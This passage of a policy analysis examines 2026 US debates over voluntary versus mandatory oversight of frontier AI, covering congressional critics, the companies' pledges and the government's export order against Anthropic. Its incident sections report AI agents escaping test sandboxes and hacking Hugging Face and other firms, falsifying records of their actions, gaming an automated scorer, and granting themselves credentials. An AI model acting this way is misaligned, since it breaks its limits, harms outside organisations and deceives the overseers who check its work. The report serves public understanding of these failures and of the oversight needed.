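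Liccardo was describing a government that intervenes erratically, not one that stays away. His account probably fits the first half of 2026 better than Beyer's, particularly given the export controls that officials used against Anthropic in June. Beyer's phrase better describes the law, since no federal statute sets safety rules for releasing a frontier model.

### Should companies be able to say no?

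Gottheimer would keep the order's basic design but make it mandatory. In his office's statement, he said developers of dangerous models must share them with the government and relevant operators of critical infrastructure before releasing them to the public. He said the process "can't be bureaucratic", but "it shouldn't be optional". He would also need to widen the order's scope beyond cyber skills, because he included models that might help someone create a bioweapon.

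Gottheimer said that after Anthropic announced Mythos, the country saw that "good actors" will work quickly with the government to protect vulnerable organisations, but he warned that "there are bad actors out there." A voluntary system covers only the developers that agree to be examined, and those with something to hide have the most reason to refuse.

Gottheimer's logic is sound, though he did not name a company that had refused. But his division between good and bad actors overlooks that a company can cooperate with officials in good faith and still fail to control its own tests. Over the summer, OpenAI submitted Astra for review, and its models also broke into Hugging Face.

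Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was much harsher. On 3 August, when officials said they had finished the framework but had not published it, he wrote that the voluntary approach was "completely failing to keep us safe". The progressive news site Common Dreams also quotes him complaining that Trump had set up a review "that no one has seen". In the same article, Lieu objected that any AI company "can totally ignore it".

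Casar could not have known enough to say "completely failing", because the framework was new and the public had no way to find out whether any review had caught a problem. He also accused Trump of taking "millions from AI billionaires" and being too busy "cashing in" to act. Common Dreams reports that companies in the industry are among the donors to Trump's 2024 campaign and his White House ballroom. This shows a conflict of interest worth asking about, but not that donations shaped the order. Members of Congress who took no such money also prefer light regulation, and several of the companies have asked for more regulation.

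On 19 November, Jacobs released the outline of a bill with Beyer and Rep. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," she said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She complained that companies "write their own rules" while their models escape from tests and hack other firms, and said that safety should never depend on "a company's promise".

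Taken literally, Jacobs's principle is too strong. American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members. But the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises that body and must approve its rules, and brokers can't opt out of them. The example supports a narrower principle, that self-regulation tends to be backed by a public authority. Neither the June order nor the Accord provides one. Her remark about companies writing their own rules is also truer of federal policy than of the whole country, since California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI.

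### Republican critics

Maloy made the case for binding rules in milder language. She said companies building the most powerful systems should be able to show that "they've done their homework" before releasing them widely. She wants "an outside set of eyes" to check the work and wants Utah and other states to be able to add safeguards. As a Republican, she can object to the lack of a requirement without attacking a president of her own party, and she did not mention Trump or the June order.

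Hawley has gone further than any other Republican senator, though his target is also mostly the companies. A week after the June order, he wrote in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026), "Tech companies won't change unless the law forces them to change." That sentence introduced a bill on chatbots that harm children, and the essay doesn't discuss the order. By September he was applying the same idea to frontier models. He and Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told congressional leaders in a letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). On the day of the Accord, Hawley called in the *Washington Post* for mandatory testing before release.

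The following day he chaired a Senate hearing on AI systems that hack on their own. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that his position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. He wanted to discuss liability, meaning who pays when a system does damage. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said of AI agents. He argued that if a recklessly designed agent crashes a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible.

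Beyer objects that nobody has to examine a model before its release, while Hawley objects that developers may not have to pay for the harm it causes afterwards. Hawley predicted that companies would "pay a little bit more attention" in training if they expected to be liable. That seems plausible for a crashed hospital system, where a court can identify a victim and calculate the damages. Liability is less reassuring for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

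Existing law covers part of what Hawley wants. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that state tort law, under which people sue for injuries, and the FTC's power over unfair practices could support civil cases against developers. He said criminal law fits less well because hacking charges may require proof of intent, a standard lawmakers wrote with human offenders in mind.

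Hawley is suspicious even of companies that ask for regulation. Some executives had warned that AI might threaten humanity while also seeking relief from antitrust law and a role in drafting the rules. "No to the antitrust exemption. No to them writing the regulations," he replied, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He said he did not know whether AI threatens human survival, but argued that a company should not be able to announce that its product is out of control and also avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

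Few other Republicans at the hearing joined him. Sen. Ashley Moody of Florida asked witnesses about transparency and incident reporting, but Sens. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa mainly stressed competition with China.

### The letter of 15 September

The broadest criticism came from ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, in a letter to Johnson and Jeffries. The letter was dated 15 September and released the next day, shortly before the House recessed until after the midterm elections. Beyer and Trahan led the group. The other Democrats were Lieu, Jacobs, Foushee, Gabe Amo of Rhode Island and Veronica Escobar of Texas. The Republicans were Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania.

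A bipartisan group of lawmakers led by Lori Trahan and Don Beyer asked House leaders to "immediately take up legislation that would strengthen AI oversight, security, and transparency". They wrote that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills and that members had others ready for committees to consider. They particularly wanted to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) links the appeal to the attack on Hugging Face and to warnings from people inside AI companies.

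The request was broad enough to unite lawmakers who disagreed about what to pass. Lieu and Foushee publicly opposed Obernolte and Trahan's draft in June, but all four signed the letter three months later. They agreed that the House should act, but not on whether it should override state laws.

In their letter, the members wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed that the country "cannot rely on" companies' "risky testing protocols and self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". They called for "robust monitoring and independent oversight" instead, according to MeriTalk.

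"Self-selected" means each company decides which incidents to disclose, when, and in how much detail. After a month without disclosures, Congress therefore can't tell whether nothing went wrong or companies didn't report what did. A company that discloses its incidents may also look more dangerous than one that stays silent, and so have a reason to disclose less next time.

Companies may not know everything they ought to report. The members cited an outside review that found OpenAI's agents exploring ways to conceal or falsify records of what they had done. A legal duty to report would not by itself reveal what a company has failed to notice, which may be why the letter also asks for monitoring.

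The companies deserve some credit, because much of the members' evidence came from disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and OpenAI's agents had undergone an independent review. Voluntary reporting gave ten members of Congress enough information to alarm them, but they could not tell from it how much information was missing.

The letter also identified a gap that Beyer's June statement had missed. He had complained about models reaching the public without review, but these incidents happened while companies were testing models internally. Replacing "voluntary" with "mandatory" in section 3 might not have prevented them, because the order gives the government access for a period tied to a planned release. At Hawley's hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended a more direct remedy, which was to require evaluations by people embedded in the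 companies during development and internal use.

### Reactions to the Accord

When a reporter asked Trump on 29 September why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

Sen. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, told the Senate the same day that the issue was whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price, not whether to trust "any individual CEO or board of directors". (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on the stock market.) A disaster would hurt the share price too, which gives companies some reason to be careful. But a company gains from an early release almost at once, while an accident may never happen, or may happen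 to somebody else.

Sen. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Rep. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, objected to "another closed-door meeting, and more promises made and broken in secret", quoted in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). The meeting was closed, but Trump published the Accord the same day, so the promises were not secret. Clarke's complaint would apply better to the audits, because companies may keep the results private and the public could miss a broken promise.

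Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) reports that at the hearing the next day, Blumenthal responded to Trump's phrase "morally binding" by saying companies could simply choose to stop being "morally bound". Sen. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said Congress needed to be involved to make sure companies' commitments "are not just empty declarations". Unlike Warren, Kim was open to building on what companies had already done. A day earlier, he had acknowledged steps some of them had taken, while supporting a bill from Warner with enforceable standards. Sen. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked Warner's request to pass the bill without a vote.

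Sen. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was more patient. He doubted that one meeting could settle AI regulation but saw value in "getting the process started". He suggested convening the industry to work out "self-imposed regs" and perhaps a certification, similar to international standards for quality management. Hawley would presumably object to the industry's role, since he had just opposed letting companies write the rules.

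### What the next president could revoke

Another criticism is that even if the June order worked perfectly, any president, including Trump, could revoke it.

Obernolte and Trahan made this argument two days after the signing, in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). They reported broad agreement that the order was an important step, but wrote that the rules for AI must be "durable enough to survive changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities". They argued that both parties would have to write such rules, because otherwise the next majority would have every reason to undo them.

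Biden's order was partly compulsory, but Trump revoked it within fifteen months. Whether a policy lasts is a separate matter from whether it is voluntary. A president can revoke a mandatory executive order in a day, but a voluntary program set up by statute would stay in force until Congress changed it. Beyer's June statement does not mention this distinction.

Some of the order's supporters share this worry for the opposite reason. Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, expected the voluntary framework to be good news, but he warns in *Beware of Today's Executive Order on AI Vanishing Without Legislation* that a later order could revoke it and "potentially impose unreasonable restrictions". *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, also from the institute, adds that leaving policy to each new president makes harm more likely, which could strengthen calls for a moratorium on AI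 development. Safety advocates who fear repeal and developers who fear a stricter replacement therefore both have reason to want a law.

A statute offers less protection if nobody enforces it. Congress can withhold money from an agency without repealing its duties, and an unsympathetic administration can let cases lapse. But a president could not abolish a statutory review without the agreement of Congress.

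### Secrecy or voluntariness?

Beyer criticized "voluntary and classified" testing as though the two were one fault, but other critics weigh them differently. In his statement, Gottheimer objected only to the freedom to refuse a test and did not mention secrecy. He sits on the House Intelligence Committee, where classified briefings are routine, so a classified test may trouble him less than it troubles Casar or Clarke.

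The two faults call for different remedies. Publishing the White House framework would let outsiders judge its terms, but if it stayed voluntary, a company could still release a model that nobody had examined. If Congress made the review mandatory but left it secret, officials would see every covered model, while the public would have to trust that the tests were good and that companies were treated equally.

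Voluntariness is the more basic fault when the aim is to prevent a dangerous release, because publishing the review's rules would not by itself oblige companies to follow them. Secrecy matters more for holding officials to account, and would matter even more if the review were compulsory. A company can leave a voluntary scheme it thinks unfair, but under a mandatory one it would need published rules to show that officials had broken them. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article posted in August by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, gives the two faults roughly the same priority. It mentions the unpublished language in one sentence and gives far more space to mandatory standards, which it calls "necessary".

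### Who should do the testing?

Critics who agree that scrutiny should be mandatory disagree about who should do it. Hawley and Blumenthal want the Energy Department to run a programme for advanced AI. Developers would have to submit information to it before deploying a system, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Warner would give a new board in the Commerce Department early access to models.

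Obernolte and Trahan would rely on private auditors. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes them as "independent verification organizations" that CAISI would license. In a statement from his office, Obernolte presented "independent evaluation" as a way for oversight to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation".

Government testers don't depend on developers for business, and they can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. The Energy Department, for example, runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. But the government would have to pay for the staff. Steidler puts CAISI's annual budget at $20 million and reports that Kratsios told the House Science Committee in July he agreed it should rise to $100 million. Private testers may find it easier to hire specialists, but if a developer chooses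 and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

Cruz objected that Warner's bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". Democrats who distrust the current administration might share his concern, since the officials examining models under a mandatory scheme today would work for Trump.

An opinion article, Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, proposes dividing oversight between private verifiers and the government. The verifiers would test the models themselves, not just check whether a company had followed its own safety plan. CAISI, working with national security agencies, the White House science office and outside experts, would decide how much risk is acceptable, so developers would no longer set the standard for their own products. The arrangement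 would still need a competent government office to decide which verifiers to license and to notice when one passes a model it should have failed.

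## What do the events of 2026 show about voluntary oversight?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Most of the break-ins happened before agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August, so they can't show whether that framework works. They are better evidence of which dangers a pre-release review can address, and of how outsiders learn about accidents that nobody has to report.

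### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because they would have hidden the models' full ability, and had tried to seal the test environment off from the internet. The models, running as agents (copies that carry out long tasks with little supervision), reached the internet anyway, and hundreds of agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that peaked between 11 and 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

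Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI's staff found the evidence on 20 July, after an internal alert on 19 July, and the company publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

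OpenAI had missed earlier chances to respond. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet, and that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Government officials might have made the same mistake as the on-call staff, but the June order did not require OpenAI to tell them about either signal.

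OpenAI then invited in the research organisations METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. They identified about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation but were exchanging messages on an improvised board. About 700 of these joined the attack. MeriTalk reported that agents had successfully falsified records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, though the researchers described this as small-scale.

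METR and Redwood's work changed the public account of what had happened. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. The two organisations found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems properly, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automated scorer into accepting those answers. This finding is more troubling for anyone who relies on test results, including government testers. OpenAI had labelled its first account preliminary, so the error isn't a sign of bad faith, but the public might still believe that account if nobody else had investigated.

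OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. The researchers agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were, how far the security failures extended or how well the company had investigated and repaired them, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. According to Greenblatt (2026), OpenAI limited the scope to 7–13 July. Mission Local reports a longer period, starting on 26 June, but both periods exclude the warning in May. The researchers stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Their report therefore provides good evidence about the agents' behaviour, but little about whether OpenAI's managers acted properly on what they knew.

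### What came out afterwards

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on 23 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day, staff had found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. The tests used an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had realised that the environment was connected to the internet. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic at first managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

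Anthropic's first search of its own files missed one of the four cases, even though the company was looking for a known type of event that OpenAI's disclosure had just described. Ynet's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident* reports that the break-in happened in January and went undetected until August, and that Anthropic announced it on 9 September. The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

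Meta's case is harder to classify as a voluntary disclosure, because Fortune (2026) credits the news site The Information with reporting the incident first. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates the company's statement to 5 August. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, as Willison (2026) noted on his software blog. Irregular, which was involved in the Meta incident, had also run the Google test. A reviewer who examines one company's model is unlikely to find a fault at a shared contractor, though such a fault can affect several developers at once.

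Journalists uncovered another case. According to Mission Local, Reuters reporting in September tied OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. In a further incident, an AI system gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its developer learned of this in August, and the Australian government received a report on 10 September.

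US law on AI required few, if any, of these disclosures. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and all three define the term identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

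On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a California emergency services official, told state legislators that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold". Sixteen days later, METR and Redwood published evidence that agents had tampered with logs. This strengthens the case that the agents used deception, but a lawyer would still have to show an increased risk of catastrophe.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When the victim or the public heard | Did a US AI law require a report? |
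|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, fourth case** | January | Anthropic, in August | Public: 9 September | Probably not |
| **Anthropic, first three cases** | From April | Anthropic, on 23–24 July | Anthropic notified victims on 27 July; public: 30 July | No, according to Mission Local |
| **OpenAI, German website** | May | OpenAI's date of discovery is unclear | Public: September, through Reuters | No, according to Mission Local |
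| **Google, three companies** | May | Unclear | Public: September | Probably not |
| **Australian Medicare portal** | June | The developer, in August | Australian government: 10 September | Probably not |
| **OpenAI, Hugging Face** | Peak on 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Public: 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI | No, according to a California official |
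| **Meta, one company** | By early August | Unclear | Public: early August | No, according to Mission Local |

"Probably not" in the table is based on the same reading of the state laws, applied to cases with no known injury. It does not cover other duties, such as those under data-breach laws that may require a hacked company to notify its customers.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the final text of the voluntary framework contains no process for companies to report incidents publicly. Officials presented the document to industry at a meeting in early August but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so companies were working largely from memory. A White House official told Axios that work with industry to carry out the framework was continuing.

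The European Union requires developers to report serious incidents, but this requirement may also fail to cover unreleased models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office. However, The Next Web points out that the duty to report begins only once a developer places a model on the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had not been placed on the market.

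### Would a review before release have caught them?

The voluntary scheme probably would not have covered the most serious incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it primarily to an internal research prototype that was "not intended for release", while the June order ties government access to a planned release. Even if every developer had joined the scheme and submitted every model it planned to release, the order would have given officials no occasion to examine this one. OpenAI's first announcement obscured this by calling the prototype a "pre-release model", a description the company clarified on 28 July.

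Some of the other models were closer to public release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, is now an OpenAI product. Anthropic's January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Axios also reports that on 19 July a model from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI later submitted for government review, created an administrator credential for itself inside OpenAI's systems. A review before release might have revealed such tendencies, but it would have come too late to prevent damage during development.

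Government testing might also have revealed nothing. In its later assessment of the four incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company's auditors could presumably see more of the model's history than a government tester who gets up to 30 days with it. Anthropic has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including one that puts a model in a misconfigured environment with no legitimate solution. Future audits may do better, but the company describes the field as "unsettled science".

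The June order's benchmark measures cyber skill, so even a good test of the model would have missed what went wrong. OpenAI already expected the prototype to be skilled at hacking, which is why it was running the evaluation. The failures were in the test environment's containment, the monitoring and, in part, the training. Axios reports that OpenAI found it had sometimes rewarded agents during training for exploiting flaws in their environment. One agent copied the answer from a program it was meant to recreate and was rewarded for completing the task. A tester who receives the finished model may observe the resulting habit, but can't see the rewards that encouraged it or inspect the environment that failed to contain the model.

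These incidents therefore give more support to critics who want oversight of development and internal use than to those who want review before release. Gottheimer would make the order's review compulsory before a public release, but that alone would not have covered the Hugging Face prototype. Senator Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, called for "federal testing standards, containment requirements, and disclosure obligations" in an August letter about the Meta incident (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report periodically on models that the public cannot use, partly because reports tied to a launch give companies a reason to rush their assessments.

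California has begun to address this with a law that requires large frontier developers to send the state periodic assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But the developers write these assessments themselves, so the assessments won't report escaped agents that a company doesn't know about.

Government testing also has risks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for an evaluation, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Even a competent public body can have the kind of accident that critics want it to prevent. More compulsory testing without rules on containment could lead to more such accidents.

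The June order could still give defenders their head start on software flaws even if it prevented no laboratory accidents. The framework may also go further than the order's text, since officials who had seen how well new models could hack might have pressed developers to strengthen their test environments. But one of Axios's sources paraphrased the government's definition of a covered frontier model as "you know what I mean", which gives little reason to expect the framework to be precise.

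### What the companies did without orders

The best evidence for the voluntary approach also comes from these months. OpenAI published a 37-page report documenting warnings it had missed, and it gave outside researchers transcripts that no law required it to share. Anthropic announced break-ins that the first victims it contacted had not noticed, though it could probably have kept quiet without breaking any AI law.

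Both companies also stopped work. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 18 August 2026) and delayed Astra. In a post that month, it said that "a significant number of workloads" involving Astra and its cyber models remained paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had become the second leading developer to reveal such a pause. It had stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its in-house tests. According to OODA Loop, it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task) for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed the pause, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or better monitoring. Axios'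 *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, while product teams stopped developing new features.

OpenAI went further in late September. The Associated Press reported that it had paused training of its latest models, and Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that it had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This episode is the hardest for critics to dismiss, because OpenAI gave up a product launch over a safety problem its own staff had found. A licensing law would also aim to prevent the release of a model with such a problem.

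These steps were voluntary in that no regulator had ordered them, but the companies were under pressure. By late August Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states had told it to preserve its documents. California's attorney general also announced an investigation. A company that expects to explain itself to prosecutors has good reason to look careful, and outsiders can't tell that motive from sincere concern for safety. Either way, existing law deserves some of the credit that defenders of voluntary oversight give to the companies.

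The companies also decided for themselves what to pause and when to start again. OpenAI's two-week pause may have been long enough to fix the problems, but no outside body had to agree that it was. A company that pauses alone may also fall behind rivals that continue. Anthropic appeared to recognise this when it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry.

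Disclosure has a similar weakness, because outside events prompted most of it. OpenAI investigated after Hugging Face had gone public, and Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's announcement. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that silence from Google, Meta and others did not necessarily mean they had had no incidents. Meta confirmed one within weeks, and Google's had already happened in May. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, the disclosures that followed might have come much later or not at all.

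METR now wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. These cases suggest that the incidents in the table are part of a wider pattern of behaviour, though not all are as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

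### Pledges from 2023 to 2026

Conduct in a crisis is one test of voluntary oversight. Another is whether companies keep promises they made before the crisis.

In July 2024 *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven companies that had made commitments to the Biden White House what they had done in the year since. It found progress on technical work, such as attacking their own models to find flaws and marking AI-made content, but much less on transparency and accountability to outsiders. This is unsurprising, because a company can benefit from what it learns by testing its own product, while opening itself to outside judgement has a clearer downside. The review relied largely on the companies' own replies, so it was better evidence that they were doing some of the promised work than that they were doing it well.

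Anthropic's promise to pause had been stricter as written. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as models become more powerful, the company had promised to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change removed the promise when Anthropic would be most tempted to break it, because a developer in a close race has the most to lose by stopping.

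The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain danger points, according to KQED. The institute campaigns for stronger regulation, so its grades involve some judgement, but anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy.

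Yet Anthropic did pause some of its training in August, only months after dropping the promise. Neither the promise nor its removal was a reliable guide to what the company would do. The pause was much narrower than a halt to development, and it followed public embarrassment. It doesn't show what the company would do if it found a serious danger before anyone else knew and a rival was about to overtake it.

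On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with access similar to that of its employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the agreements as credible and useful but concluded that they fall short of Altman's promise.

The details mostly support him. Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Goodfire's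 work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work.

Employees normally have broader access than this. Mowshowitz notes that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages and that the company limits which staff they may talk to. None of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This omission is similar to the limits OpenAI set on the Hugging Face review. METR had asked to study internal incidents and used the Hugging Face attack as its example.

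The publication terms give Apollo more freedom than a sceptic might expect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce has less freedom because it can't publish results about internal-only models, which included the Hugging Face prototype.

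Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. They had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face report, so they know how such access works, but they also have reason to resent the company. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He thought Altman had already settled the matter publicly.

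It is too early to say that Altman broke his word. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and it and Transluce intend to carry out a longer assessment with wider access in early 2027. Still, OpenAI presented the November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's September promise. OpenAI can plausibly claim to have met the Accord, which calls only for an independent external auditor or evaluator. But Altman promised "employee-level access," which is specific enough for outsiders to see that the company has not yet provided it.

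These events don't show how often AI companies keep their promises. The sample is small, and journalists have more reason to report a weakened promise than a kept one. There is also no comparison group of similar companies facing the same events under a well-designed law. California's law was binding and in force in July, but according to the state, it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. If a law doesn't cover the relevant events, the public can learn less from it than from a company's voluntary disclosure.

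The record does show that companies control the terms of their voluntary promises. Anthropic could rewrite its promise to pause without anyone's consent, and OpenAI could decide how much access for evaluators satisfied its promise. A company may have good reasons for such changes, and Anthropic's concern about competitors is real. But a government that relies on these promises has to accept whatever the company later decides they mean. Legislators can weaken a law too, but they have to vote to do it, and the company bound by the law cannot change it alone.

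## Does the government already control releases in practice?

"Light" is an odd description of federal regulation when the government can order a company to restrict access to its models. Such an order is binding, unlike the company's own promises, which it can rewrite. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening.

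Some observers therefore call federal policy informal rather than light. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, described a Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration has built the equivalent of a licensing regime, in which officials set a model's standards, choose its early users and decide when the public gets it. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar view by 26 June. These writers rely on much the same few events, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

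### The order against Anthropic

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and was for general users, while Mythos has some safeguards lifted and went to a restricted group (The National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had released Fable only that week.

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Commerce Secretary Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

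The order did not forbid Americans to use Fable. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, acknowledges that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But a company facing criminal penalties had good reason not to guess its customers' nationality, so the order still explains Fable's suspension.

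On 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence but left the restrictions on Fable in place. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days from the order to its withdrawal, a figure that matches the dates of the two letters.

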